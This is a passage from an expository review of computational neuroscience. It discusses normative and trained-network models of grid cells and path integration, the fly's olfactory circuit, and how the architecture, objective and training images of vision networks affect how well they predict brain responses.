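The reply also claimed that bell-curve targets can produce lattices with the right settings, and included code that did so. This would matter because bell curves are much closer to the shape of real place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a more complex architecture, similar to Banino's, and produced square lattices rather than hexagonal ones. The lattices also depended on other choices, disappearing when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout or changed the training method, although the network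 could still path integrate.

Schaeffer and colleagues also report a result that contradicts the theory. The theory predicts that a ban on negative outputs will favour hexagonal lattices over square ones, but their networks developed both, and the ban raised the scores for square symmetry more than for hexagonal symmetry. The theory describes the best solution to a simplified problem, and trained networks evidently don't always reach it.

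In a further rebuttal, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) analysed biological place cells from 320 recording sessions. The theory requires translation invariance, which means that the similarity between the population's activity at two positions depends only on the displacement between them. The recorded cells departed from this significantly more than the artificial place cells in the models. Some departure was to be expected, since the artificial cells were idealised. More importantly, the strongest patterns in the recorded correlations weren't periodic, and the theory needs periodic patterns to produce a lattice.

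Recordings of place cells' firing show no inhibitory surround either. Sorscher and colleagues had suggested that the surround might exist in the input to place cells, below the threshold for firing. In their rebuttal, Schaeffer and colleagues compiled published voltage recordings from inside place cells and found no surround there. It might still exist in the input from grid cells alone, but they know of no data or technique that could test this.

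By this stage the two sides agreed that most networks that path integrate have no grid cells, that a target with a surround greatly helps to produce hexagonal grid cells, and that the method yields a single module. They still disagreed about how narrow the range of successful settings is, whether more realistic targets can work, and whether the brain contains any signal like the successful target.

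### What path integration does explain

Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the debate in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They don't consider sensitivity to settings fatal, because the brain could use the settings that work. They consider the unobserved centre-surround targets a more serious problem. They also argue that most of the models were built to explain the wrong thing. A hexagonal lattice is fairly easy to produce, but models that only encode position efficiently give cells whose lattices point in different directions, often 30 degrees apart, whereas the lattices of real grid cells in a module are aligned.

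This alignment is inefficient if the only aim is to encode position. Every cell in a module has the same activity at two places one lattice spacing apart, so the module's activity can't be used to distinguish them. Rotating some of the lattices would usually make the code more accurate. But alignment makes path integration easy, because the same step always moves the activity from one cell to the same neighbour. The review therefore takes alignment, rather than the hexagons, as the sign that grid cells are for path integration.

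Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, turned this idea into a model without any place cell targets. If g(x) is the activity of the whole population at position x, the best code minimises

∬ exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²) χ(x, x′) p(x) p(x′) dx dx′

The exponential is large when two positions have similar codes. The factor p(x) gives the frequency with which the animal visits x, and χ reduces the importance of telling very close positions apart. Firing rates can't be negative, and each neuron has a fixed budget of average squared activity. Path integration enters as a requirement that every movement Δx has a matrix T that updates the code in the same way everywhere:

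g(x + Δx) = T(Δx) g(x)

This requirement forces the code to consist of waves, and a population of N neurons can use fewer than N/2 of them. Each neuron must combine several waves to avoid negative firing with a small baseline. Because the population has only a few waves, its neurons have to use the same ones, which they can do if their firing patterns are shifted copies of a single lattice. The lattice is hexagonal because the most useful waves are longer than the smallest distance worth distinguishing but shorter than the area the animal visits, and a hexagonal arrangement fits the most waves into that range.

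Several modules appear because of the exponential. If two positions have identical codes, moving the codes 3σ apart reduces their term from 1 to about 0.01. Moving them from 3σ to 6σ apart removes only the last 0.01. A simpler measure that rewards squared distance would credit the first change with 9σ² and the second with 27σ², so it would keep separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington call such measures linear, because they correspond to what a linear decoder can read. With fewer neurons than positions, they find these optimal codes:

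| | Linear measure | Nonlinear measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Position only** | Place cells | Cells with many scattered firing places |
| **Position and path integration** | One grid module | Several grid modules |

When there are more neurons than positions, all four cases give place cells. In this account, grid cells therefore depend on a physical constraint, the limited number of neurons, as well as on nonnegative firing and limited activity. They also depend on the environment, because the update rule works only if a step north has the same effect everywhere.

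Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Principle of Isomorphism* that the structure of the task fixes the shape of a grid-cell module's population activity but not the tuning of its cells. Walking one lattice spacing in either of two directions returns a module to the same pattern of activity, so its patterns form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They show that a code for path integration on a plane must have this shape if its patterns form a continuous surface that is bounded and has no edges. They then built a network whose activity always formed a torus and varied the size of the torus. Hexagonal firing appeared only at intermediate sizes. Firing was diffuse when the torus was small and closer to square when it was large, and they leave open what selects the right size. Their argument for the torus also relies partly on a physical limit, because it infers that the surface is bounded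 from the fact that firing rates are bounded.

### How velocity moves the code

None of these models explains how the brain updates its grid code. The entorhinal cortex also contains conjunctive cells, which fire on the same kind of lattice as ordinary grid cells but only when the animal faces a particular direction. In the leading circuit model, each ordinary grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice, and these excite ordinary cells whose lattices are shifted in the direction of travel. When the animal moves east, the conjunctive cells tuned to east are the most active, and they shift the activity in one direction through the module. Dorrell and Whittington report that connections estimated from recordings match this shifted pattern.

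Standard recurrent networks trained on path integration instead track position with band cells, which fire in parallel bands and each track movement along one direction. These networks can keep track of position even without their grid cells, which seem to form from the bands because the loss rewards a lattice. Dorrell and colleagues' model can't show which cells perform path integration, because it gives each movement its own matrix and leaves out the neurons that would represent velocity. A network and a brain can therefore have similar grid cells but use them for different purposes.

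The journal eLife published Dorrell and Whittington's review in July 2026 with reports from three reviewers, who all thought it overstated the experimental evidence for path integration. Damage to the entorhinal cortex impairs path integration, and so does a genetic change in mice that disrupts grid cells but spares other spatial cells. But rodent tasks that require only path integration are hard to design, and one reviewer noted that researchers still debate whether grid cells perform path integration or receive its result. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate their claims, though they still think the combined evidence favours path integration.

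Another objection was that real modules are less uniform than the theory assumes. Their cells differ slightly in spacing and orientation, and a single cell fires more strongly at some points of its lattice than at others. Such differences could help encode position, which would weaken the case against efficient coding. The same reviewer suggested that if path integration and efficiency give only one module, the others might need a different theory instead of one more constraint. Dorrell and Whittington replied that they know of no alternative explanation.

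### When some combination is bound to fit

The reviewer's question applies to every normative model, one that explains a neural structure as the best solution to a problem under constraints. Suppose a modeller makes ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to forbid negative firing rates or penalise large weights, which gives 1,024 possible combinations. Suppose also that each combination has a 1 percent chance (an invented figure) of producing hexagonal patterns for reasons unrelated to the brain. If the combinations are independent, about ten will produce the patterns, and the chance that none will is only about 1 in 30,000. Finding one combination that works is therefore weak evidence about the brain.

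Some choices of constraint are hard to notice. Dorrell and Whittington discuss a model that preserves distances between nearby positions. It produces hexagonal firing when total activity is constrained, but not when squared activity is. Both are reasonable measures of energy use, as in the work on predictive coding, and nobody has a biological reason to prefer the one that produces hexagonal firing.

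When a normative model fails, a modeller can also always make the system optimal again by assuming another hidden constraint. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) argues that normative models are often most useful when they show a system performing below its optimum, because the gap can reveal an unexpected goal or constraint. The successive changes to grid cell models can be read as discoveries of this kind or as assumptions added to rescue the models. Theorists added path integration when position coding alone gave misaligned lattices, and changed the measure when linear measures gave only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues' own later model, which does produce several modules, combines a limit on activity, a fixed total size for the population's response, a term that preserves distances and a term that separates positions.

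One of the eLife reviewers made a related complaint that some models try to identify the function of grid cells and the right settings at the same time, which encourages modellers to adjust the settings until grids appear. Dorrell and Whittington reject the distinction between function and settings. They argue that the settings are part of the theory, so a theory that works only in a narrow range is a claim about that range. This is fair, in that a narrow range doesn't refute a theory. But if the modeller found the range by looking for grids, the grids are poor evidence for the theory.

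The opposite problem is a task that is too easy. Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, points out that if random mechanisms perform well, maximising performance predicts very little about the mechanism. Path integration in a small room seems to be such a task, since most of the 11,000 networks solved it. In 2022, Schaeffer and colleagues suggested harder requirements, including an error-correcting code whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of neurons. These requirements are also better motivated than a centre-surround target, because an animal that travels far through a noisy world would benefit from both error correction and high capacity.

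### Making the choice of constraints testable

Bialek gives an example of a constraint argument that leaves little room for adjustment. An insect's compound eye has many small lenses. If the head has radius R and each lens has width d, neighbouring lenses point in directions about d/R apart, so smaller lenses give a sharper image. But light of wavelength λ spreads by an angle of about λ/d when it passes through a lens, so smaller lenses also blur the image. The two effects balance when

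d ≈ √(λR)

An insect with a head four times as wide should therefore have lenses twice as wide. Barlow measured insects of many species in a Cambridge museum, and their lenses followed this rule. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and the wavelength and the radius can be measured separately.

The closest equivalent for grid cells concerns the ratio between the spacings of successive modules. In *The Sense of Place*, Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2013) assumed that the brain uses as few neurons as possible to reach a given spatial resolution. In a simplified version of their argument, each module locates the animal r times more precisely than the one before. In two dimensions, each module then needs a number of neurons proportional to r², and the number of modules needed is proportional to 1/ln r. The total number of neurons is therefore proportional to r²/ln r, which is smallest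 when r is √e, or about 1.65. For realistic neurons, they predicted a ratio between 1.4 and 1.7.

This is a much stronger kind of result than a spacing set by the width of a target, but it is weaker than the insect example, because the measurements came before the theory and some other ratios do almost as well as the best one. In the simplified version, a ratio of 1.4 requires only 7 percent more neurons than the best ratio, and a ratio of 2 only 6 percent more. The measured ratio is also less certain than it seemed. Early experiments found ratios between 1.4 and 1.7, while Schaeffer and colleagues give 1.2 to 1.5. According to Dorrell and Whittington, it is unclear whether the ratio is constant, and a theory based on brain development predicts varying ratios that seem to fit just as well.

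Reporting every setting would have shortened the dispute, because readers of the early papers couldn't know that the code used softmaxes or how many targets the modellers had tried. A parameter sweep lets readers see how much of the result depends on the sweep's limits, although the modeller still has influence by choosing those limits, as the competing tests of target width show.

Measuring each constraint separately is more demanding. The ingredients of grid cell models differ greatly in how much independent support they have:

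| Ingredient | What it helps to explain | Support apart from grid patterns |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonnegative firing** | Hexagonal lattice | Certain |
| **Limited neurons and activity** | Grid cells instead of place cells | Strong in general, but the exact limit is unknown |
| **Path integration** | Aligned, shifted lattices | Considerable, though the experiments are hard to isolate |
| **Nonlinear measure of code quality** | Several modules | Plausible, since neurons are nonlinear, but not measured |
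| **Centre-surround targets** | A preferred spacing | Recordings of place cells count against them |

A statistical test can then ask whether a neural system is better at a proposed function than chance would make it. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, start with a utility function U(θ), which scores how well a system with parameters θ performs. They assume that its parameters follow a distribution

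P(θ) ∝ exp(β U(θ))

When β is zero, every parameter value is equally likely and the system isn't optimised. As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the best values. The test compares how well a positive β and a β of zero fit the recorded data, and simulations of unoptimised systems show how large a difference in fit could arise by chance. A system can pass without being exactly optimal, which is more realistic for something that evolved.

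For grid cells, θ could be the orientations of the lattices in a module, and U could be how accurately the cells encode position. Since rotating the lattices usually improves accuracy, a real module would probably do worse than most random arrangements, and the test would count against position coding alone. A utility that also rewards easy path integration should favour the real module. But researchers could still choose a utility after seeing the data. If a researcher tries 20 irrelevant and independent utility functions at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Researchers need to fix the utility and the permitted range of θ before looking at the data, or correct for the number of choices they tried. Młynarski and colleagues also note that a normative theory usually makes interesting predictions only once its constraints have numerical values,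 and those values have to come from measurements.

Adjusting a model to fit a result is hardest when nobody has measured that result yet. Hand-built circuit models of grid cells have predicted such results well. They implied that the relationships between cells in a module should stay the same across environments and even during sleep, and that the module's activity should form a torus. Later recordings confirmed both. Normative models have a shorter record of such predictions. Dorrell and colleagues predicted that modules should lie at small angles to one another, which agrees with measurements published both before and after their paper.

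The normative theories have done worse in three dimensions. They almost always predict that the grid cells of an animal moving through a volume will fire in a densely packed three-dimensional lattice, but the recorded cells fire at scattered places with no overall lattice. Dorrell and Whittington told their reviewers that new work from 2026 explains these recordings as a sequence of flat, two-dimensional grids. If so, the theory should predict from an animal's movements alone which planes it will use, before anyone examines the firing of its grid cells.

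## The fly's olfactory circuit in trained networks

Most tests of grid cell models compare patterns of firing. The fruit fly's sense of smell allows a stricter test because researchers have mapped much of the fly's brain synapse by synapse. They can use this map, called a connectome, to compare a trained network's connections with the fly's.

A fly has about 50 types of odour receptor, and each of its receptor neurons typically makes only one of them. All the neurons with the same receptor send their axons to the same small ball of tissue in the brain, called a glomerulus. Projection neurons, most of which serve a single glomerulus, carry the signal along two routes. One leads to the lateral horn, which handles innate reactions to smells. The other leads to a much larger group of neurons called Kenyon cells, which the fly uses to learn what smells mean. Each Kenyon cell receives input from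 about four to ten projection neurons, in combinations with no apparent pattern.

Mice have a similar circuit with about 1,000 receptor types. The mouse and fly lineages separated some 500 million years ago, and the mouse circuit develops from different genes and through a different process. The design therefore seems to have evolved twice.

### Training a network with the fly's layers

*Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested whether training a neural network would also produce the fly's olfactory circuit. The network had 50 receptor types, 500 receptor neurons, 50 projection neurons, 2,500 Kenyon cells and 100 output units. At first every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, so each receptor neuron made all 50 receptors.

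Each artificial odour was a list of 50 numbers, one for each receptor type, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The researchers drew 200 prototype odours in the same way and assigned them at random to 100 classes, two to a class. Every other odour belonged to the class of its nearest prototype. They trained the network to classify odours using a million examples.

The second prototype makes the task hard enough to need the circuit. The squared distance between an odour x and a prototype p is

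|x|² − 2 p·x + |p|²

The first term is the same for every prototype, so the nearest prototype has the highest value of p·x − |p|²/2. With one prototype per class, an output unit could calculate this value directly as a weighted sum of the receptor inputs. With two unrelated prototypes per class, a single weighted sum no longer works.

The network's connections up to the Kenyon cells, and the outputs of all its units, could not be negative. These limits have a physical basis, since a neuron can't make a negative amount of a receptor and the synapses are excitatory. A normalisation step stopped projection neurons from responding to every odour or to none. Training also permanently removed connections that fell below a small threshold, although the Kenyon cells' inputs became sparse even without this step. The network had no penalty on energy use or wiring length and, by default, no noise.

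After training, it classified about 75 percent of new odours correctly, where guessing would give 1 percent. Its connections had become much like the fly's:

| | Fly | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| **Receptor types per receptor neuron** | Usually 1 | 1 |
| **Receptor types per projection neuron** | Usually 1 | 1 |
| **Inputs per Kenyon cell (standard deviation)** | 6.4 (2.7) | 5.0 (2.1) |
| **Pattern in those inputs** | None apparent | None found |

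Guangyu Robert Yang, who led the study, told MIT's McGovern Institute that the number of inputs could have been anything from one to 50. However, Wang and colleagues could count inputs only in networks whose strong and weak connections separated clearly, and they excluded the rest.

### Which features survived changes to the network

The same connections developed when the researchers changed the learning rate, added noise to the input or made the receptors' responses correlated. When odours varied widely in strength, the network needed an extra step to stay accurate, which scaled down each projection neuron's response according to the total activity of all the projection neurons. The Kenyon cells still had few inputs with this step added.

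Changing the number of units had a larger effect. With fewer Kenyon cells, projection neurons began to mix receptor types and accuracy fell. With fewer than 50 projection neurons, some had to carry signals from more than one receptor type, and accuracy also fell. With more than 50, some projection neurons still mixed receptor types, but these had weak connections to the Kenyon cells, and silencing them had little effect on accuracy.

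Wang and colleagues had copied the layered network's layer sizes from the fly, so they also trained a recurrent network without preset layer sizes. It had 2,500 units, all available at each of three processing steps, and odours entered through 500 of them. After training, about 50 units were strongly active at the second step and nearly all at the third, so the narrow middle stage had developed without a preset width. This network's accuracy was 67 percent, slightly below the layered network's. When they added a fourth step, it mostly copied the signals from the narrow stage.

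Another version learned new odour classes after its main training by changing only the connections from Kenyon cells to outputs, which is where flies are thought to store smell memories. Its Kenyon cells had 4.9 inputs on average.

### Why glomeruli form

The most important condition was the ban on negative connections. When Wang and colleagues allowed them between receptor neurons and projection neurons, each projection neuron received a dense mixture of positive and negative inputs and the glomeruli disappeared. Accuracy stayed the same, so the task doesn't require glomeruli.

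They explain the effect by arguing that Kenyon cells can separate odours best when the projection neurons are uncorrelated. If the receptors are independent, the covariance of projection neurons a and b is

Σᵢ wₐᵢ w_bᵢ σᵢ²

where wₐᵢ is the weight of receptor i in neuron a, and σᵢ² is the variance of that receptor's response. When no weight can be negative, this sum is zero only if the two neurons share no receptors. Fifty projection neurons can cover 50 receptors without sharing only if each takes one. With negative weights allowed, shared inputs can cancel, as they do in the sum and difference code for two neurons described earlier.

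This reasoning also suggests why glomeruli persist when receptors are correlated. Suppose two receptors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. If each projection neuron adds half of the other receptor's signal to its own, the correlation between the projection neurons rises to 0.93. Positive mixing increases the correlation whether or not the receptors are independent.

### What the artificial odours can show

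Real odours are mixtures of molecules that tend to occur together, and their concentrations vary widely. Wang and colleagues trained their network on odours with none of this structure, yet it still developed glomeruli and Kenyon cells with few inputs. Natural odour statistics therefore aren't necessary for either feature. The physical-constraint explanation predicts this result when a modeller keeps the constraint and replaces the natural input.

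But the artificial odours still involved assumptions. The input was already divided into 50 receptor signals, so the network only had to keep them separate and didn't have to learn which chemical features were worth detecting. The test also doesn't show whether natural odours would strengthen or weaken the result.

A further experiment showed a separate effect of the task. Wang and colleagues trained a network to report both an odour's class and its innate valence (attractive, aversive or neutral). Ten of the 50 receptor types responded especially strongly to attractive or aversive odours. The third layer split into two groups. One group had about 2,000 units with five to seven inputs each and was used to classify odours. The other had 50 to 200 units and was used to judge valence. Most of its units had a single input, much like neurons in the lateral horn. Silencing either group mainly impaired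 the task it was used for.

Both groups were under the same constraints, so the constraints alone can't determine the number of inputs. The input also mattered, because the second group formed only when some receptors responded more strongly to the innately important odours.

### The best number of inputs

Ashok Litwin-Kumar and colleagues had already approached the number mathematically in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity* (2017). They measured the dimension of the Kenyon cells' activity, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which it varies:

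dim = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. The dimension is 100 if 100 components share the variance equally, and 1 if a single component carries all of it. A higher dimension lets an output trained with a simple learning rule distinguish more odours.

Weak correlations between cells can greatly reduce the dimension. For M cells of equal variance, the formula becomes M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ²), where ρ² is the average squared correlation. With 2,500 cells and a ρ² of 0.01, the dimension is about 96.

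A Kenyon cell with one input does little more than copy a projection neuron. More inputs give its nonlinearity something to combine, but they also make cells more alike. Two cells that each choose 5 inputs at random from 50 share a tenth of them on average, while two cells with 25 inputs share half. The best number lies somewhere between, and it depends heavily on what the modeller holds fixed. Wang and colleagues give these values for 50 receptor types:

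| Assumptions | Inputs that maximise dimension |
|---|---|
| **No inhibition** | About 3 |
| **Inhibition cancels the average input** | 25 |
| **The same inhibition and a fixed total number of connections** | About 7 |

Inhibition removes the part of the signal that all the cells share, so overlap does less harm. A fixed total number of connections still favors fewer inputs per cell, because giving some cells more inputs leaves fewer connections for others. For example, 17,500 connections can supply 2,500 cells with 7 inputs each or 700 cells with 25 each.

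The last row comes closest to the fly, and its limit on connections fits the general argument that brains economize on wiring. But the answers range from 3 to 25, so a good match could also come from choosing a row after the fact. Wang and colleagues' main network reached about 5 inputs with neither inhibition nor a limit on connections, so it didn't reach that number through the mechanism in the last row. When they added feedback inhibition among the Kenyon cells, stronger inhibition raised the number from 6.7 to 9.9. The theory predicts an increase, but a much larger one.

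The theory also holds the odours and the task fixed. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* notes that such work usually assumes that the system sorts random, high-dimensional inputs into categories. Other approaches give similar numbers for different reasons. In simulations of odour mixtures, *Disorder and the neural representation of complex odors* (2017) found that classification was best when each Kenyon cell received input from 8 randomly chosen glomeruli.

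*Flexible neural connectivity under constraints on total connection strength* assumes that a Kenyon cell has a limited total connection strength S and calculates which number of inputs K gives it the widest range of ways to divide that strength. The calculation doesn't involve odours or tasks. In suitable units, the range is proportional to Sᴷ/K!, which is largest at K = 6 when S is 6.5. However, the best K rises almost in step with S, so predicting K requires a separate measurement of S.

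The number of inputs per Kenyon cell also varies between flies. According to *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, one class of these cells has fewer inputs in one mapped fly than in another.

### Larger circuits and other species

A better test is whether a theory that fits the fly also fits other animals. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 25 to 200 receptor types, N, and fitted a curve to the number of inputs. They then extended the curve to the mouse's 1,000 types:

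| | Fitted curve | Inputs at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed odour classes** | 0.37 N^0.82 | 106 |
| **New classes learned throughout life** | 2.84 N^0.12 | 7 |
| **Maximum dimension, no inhibition** | 1.16 N^0.31 | 10 |

Experiments suggest that the equivalent cells in mice have about 40 to 100 inputs. Only the task with fixed classes gives a similar number, although an animal that keeps learning is more like the second row. Neither kind of network could have negative connections, so the fifteenfold difference comes from the task and how the network learned it. In a fly-sized network, the two tasks give nearly the same number of inputs, so we can't determine which is right from the fly alone. The mouse figures are rough, and the curves are extrapolated to five times the size of the largest network trained. Wang and colleagues also caution that they tried only one form of continued learning.

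Locusts are a clearer exception to the rule of few inputs, since each of their Kenyon cells samples about 400 of 800 projection neurons. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* attributes this to the number of possible input combinations, which is largest when each cell samples half of the available inputs. That can't be the whole reason, because choosing 5 inputs from 50 already gives about 2.1 million combinations, far more than a fly has Kenyon cells. The dimension theory also predicts half when inhibition is strong and the number of connections is not limited, so locusts and flies may differ in their constraints, their odours or what they need to distinguish.

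### More realistic odours

Fernández del Castillo, Pashakhanloo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding*, varied the odour statistics directly. In their model, each odour contained a few of many possible molecules. Some molecules were common and most were rare, molecules from the same source tended to appear together, and concentrations varied over a wide range. The model maximised information about the odour, given noise in the neurons and a fixed total number of receptors in each neuron, and had no classification task.

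Each neuron came to make a single receptor type when the model had 21 types, as a fly larva does. When it had 60, about as many as an adult fly, neurons that started with several types kept them. The researchers traced this to the receptors' sensitivities, which the model had also optimised. Because only a few molecules were common, many receptors had become sensitive to the same ones, and mixing similar receptors loses little information. When they shuffled the sensitivities, producing receptors they consider closer to real ones, the pattern of one receptor type per neuron largely returned.

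They then varied the number of odour sources from 4 to 256, along with the spread of concentrations. A score of 1 means one receptor per neuron, and the starting networks scored 0.74. Networks with shuffled receptors finished between 0.84 and 0.97, and those with optimised receptors between 0.74 and 0.84. Glomeruli also formed across a wide range of environments.

Fernández del Castillo and colleagues conclude that the similarity of the receptors' tuning matters more than environment statistics. That is true of the last step in their model, but the environment also shaped the receptors. When the team made all molecules equally common, the receptors' tuning was no longer excessively similar. Odour statistics can therefore affect how neurons combine receptors by shaping what the receptors detect.

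With almost no noise, mixed and single-receptor neurons did equally well, and single-receptor neurons did better only at more realistic noise levels. Wang and colleagues' network followed the one-receptor rule even without noise, probably because it had a different objective. Without noise, mixing signals reversibly loses no information, but it can still make odours harder to classify.

Not all animals have only one type of receptor per olfactory neuron. In *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes, many olfactory neurons make several types, as Herre, Goldman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Non-canonical odor coding in the mosquito*. Caitlin Lienkaemper, Meg Younger and Gabriel Koch Ocker argue in *When non-canonical olfaction is optimal* that single-receptor neurons are most efficient in some odour environments and mixed neurons in others. If so, environment statistics determine which kind of neuron an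 animal has, at least in some species.

The evidence for this is still limited. In an earlier version of the information model (Fernández del Castillo et al., 2025), having fewer sources, each with more strongly correlated molecules, also favoured mixing when concentrations varied little. But the effect was small, and it reversed when the researchers shuffled the receptors. One of them, Jacob Zavatone-Veth, told Harvard MCB that a little mixing is tolerable but brings no great benefit. Mixing may also be a by-product of genetics, since most of the receptors that share a neuron come from closely related genes, which may switch on together.

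To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know which molecules mosquitoes and flies encounter together. Qian, Wei and colleagues (2023) offer a starting point in *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations*. They trace part of the structure of natural odours to metabolism, the chemical reactions by which living things turn one molecule into another.

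## Architecture, objective and training data in models of visual cortex

Wang and colleagues had to build and train their own networks to study the fly, but researchers who study human vision can also use hundreds of image networks that others have already trained. They measure how well each network predicts a person's or monkey's brain responses to the same photographs, usually with a fitted linear map. If two groups of networks differ in only one factor, that factor should explain any reliable difference in how well they predict brain responses.

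Published networks usually differ in several ways at once, because a laboratory with a new architecture often trains it on new data too. To isolate one factor, researchers compare published networks that match in everything else, or train new networks that differ only in that factor. They nearly always vary the architecture, the objective or the training images, and rarely the cost C in the general formula.

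### Matched comparisons

In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine neural network architectures with scans of the inferior temporal cortex (IT) in people viewing 62 object images. After training and fitting to the brain data, all nine networks explained IT's representational geometry well.

Conwell et al. (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, found that even removing convolution made very little difference to how well networks predicted brain activity. The networks without convolution were transformers and MLP-Mixers, which, unlike convolutional networks, can combine distant patches of an image from the first layer. The training task had a clear effect, and both networks trained to name categories and self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, did relatively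 well.

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (2024), by Colin Conwell, Jacob Prince and colleagues, showed that very different architectures can match the brain about equally well, according to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026). The most consistent influence on this match was the variety of images a network learns from, or its "visual diet".

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, measured how much each factor affected a related property, universality, in 162 networks, most of them from that study. They compared each network's responses to the two photographs in every pair from a set of 22,248, then broke the resulting table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Some dimensions grouped photographs by content, such as animals or food, and others by colour or texture. A dimension's universality is how closely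 dimensions in the other networks match it, and a network's score is the average over its 50 dimensions. Networks with higher scores predicted recordings from macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74.

In this table, ω² estimates the share of the variation between networks that the factor explains, and g is the difference between two group means, measured in standard deviations.

| Factor | Networks compared | Effect on universality |
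|---|---|---|
| **Architecture** | 64 ImageNet classifiers of four types | ω² = 0.07, not significant |
| **Objective** | 23 networks trained on different visual tasks | ω² = 0.60 |
| **Objective** | 9 networks trained with or without captions | ω² = 0.38, not significant |
| **Number of images** | 12 networks trained on ImageNet or a larger version of it | g = −0.18, not significant |
| **Kind of images** | 4 networks, including one trained only on faces | Score of 0.056 for faces, 0.102 to 0.106 for varied objects |

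Mahner and colleagues correctly conclude that no single design factor accounts for universality across the whole collection of networks, but the table doesn't show that the factors are unimportant. Among the 23 networks with the same architecture and images, the objective explained most of the variation. Learning to classify objects or scenes gave the most universal dimensions, and simple image-processing tasks gave the least universal ones. Training on faces alone roughly halved the universality score.

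The nonsignificant results do not rule out effects. With only nine networks, an estimated effect of 0.38 was not significant, so that comparison could easily have missed a large effect. The 95 percent interval for architecture runs from −0.02 to 0.29, so a moderate effect is still possible.

The two comparisons of training data are consistent with each other if the variety of the images matters more than their number. The larger version of ImageNet adds similar photographs, while a set of faces leaves out most of the visual world. Mahner and colleagues also compared seven networks that had learned to match images with captions from different web collections. Their universality varied less than that of seven networks picked at random. The web collections are probably all varied enough that the choice between them matters little.

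Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models*, found that networks trained to reproduce a language model's encoding of a scene's caption matched high-level visual cortex better than networks trained on category labels. Captions may help simply because they describe a whole scene, including the relations between objects that a single label leaves out. The result need not mean that language shapes human vision. Macaques have no language, yet *Monkey See, Model Knew* reports markedly similar scores for humans and macaques when vision models, language models and combined models predicted their responses to the same 1,000 photographs.

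Architecture seems to matter more in models of motion. *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* compared networks with area MT, which responds to movement. Whether the architecture was hierarchical had a much larger effect than the loss function, though the loss function had some. The training set also mattered, and the best one included both the viewer's own movement and an object's movement. So the finding that architecture matters little may hold only for recognising objects in still photographs, where several architectures are already very good.

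### Size, training and image type in one family of models

Existing networks chosen to match each other still differ slightly in how their makers trained them. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) avoided these differences by training eight versions of DINOv3, Meta's self-supervised vision transformer, from scratch. They varied the number of parameters, the length of training and the type of image.

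They compared the networks with brain scans of eight people and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of four others. MEG tracks the brain's magnetic fields and shows the timing of activity much more precisely than a scan. The main measure was the encoding score, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity. A second score measured whether early layers matched areas near V1 and late layers matched areas farther away. A third measured whether early layers matched early moments of the response and late layers matched later moments.

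Training raised the largest network's average encoding score in the scans from 0.03 to 0.09. This network has 7 billion parameters. The averages are low because they include many parts of the brain that respond weakly to pictures. The score at the best-predicted point in the cortex reached 0.45. The network reached half of its final average score after about 2 percent of training.

Size had a smaller effect. Raugel and colleagues compared four other networks, all trained on 1.7 billion images:

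| Parameters | Encoding score |
|---|---|
| **21 million** | 0.096 |
| **86 million** | 0.101 |
| **300 million** | 0.105 |
| **1.1 billion** | 0.107 |

A network about 50 times as large therefore scored 11 percent higher. The improvement was greatest in higher areas, such as parts of the prefrontal cortex, and smaller in V1 and V2.

To test the effect of image type, researchers trained three networks of 300 million parameters on 10 million images each. The first was trained on everyday photographs from Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, the second on satellite images, and the third on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on everyday photographs finished with the highest scores on every measure and did better in most brain areas, including V1.

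This experiment is one of the few that change p substantially while keeping everything else fixed, and its results support both parts of the environment explanation. Satellite and cell images contain edges and other local structure found in ordinary scenes, which would explain why training on them helps at all. But they have no faces or furniture seen from the side, so a network trained on them has less chance to learn what higher visual areas represent.

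The choice of test images complicates the comparison, because the people in the scanner viewed everyday scenes, which are unfamiliar to a network trained only on images of cells. That network's low score could mean that its representations differ from the brain's in general, or only that it handles everyday scenes badly. Testing all three networks on images unfamiliar to all of them, such as line drawings, would help distinguish these possibilities.

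Raugel and colleagues say that size, training and image type affect the scores both independently and in combination. Their results show that size matters more in some brain areas than in others, and that the differences between networks change over training. The results can't show whether size interacts with image type, for example whether extra capacity helps more with everyday photographs than with other images, because all the networks trained on satellite or cell images had 300 million parameters. Testing this would require at least one smaller or larger network trained on each.

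### The order in which brain areas were matched

During training, the DINOv3 network reached half of its final score earliest in V1 and V2 and latest in the prefrontal cortex. Across the brain areas studied, the time taken correlated at 0.91 with distance from V1. In the MEG recordings, the network likewise matched the first 200 milliseconds of the brain's response earlier in training than activity more than 1.5 seconds after the picture appeared.

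The areas that the network matched last also expand most between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88) and contain the least myelin (−0.85). They tend to have thicker cortex and slower activity as well. Raugel and colleagues suggest that the network's training may therefore model some of the order in which human vision develops.

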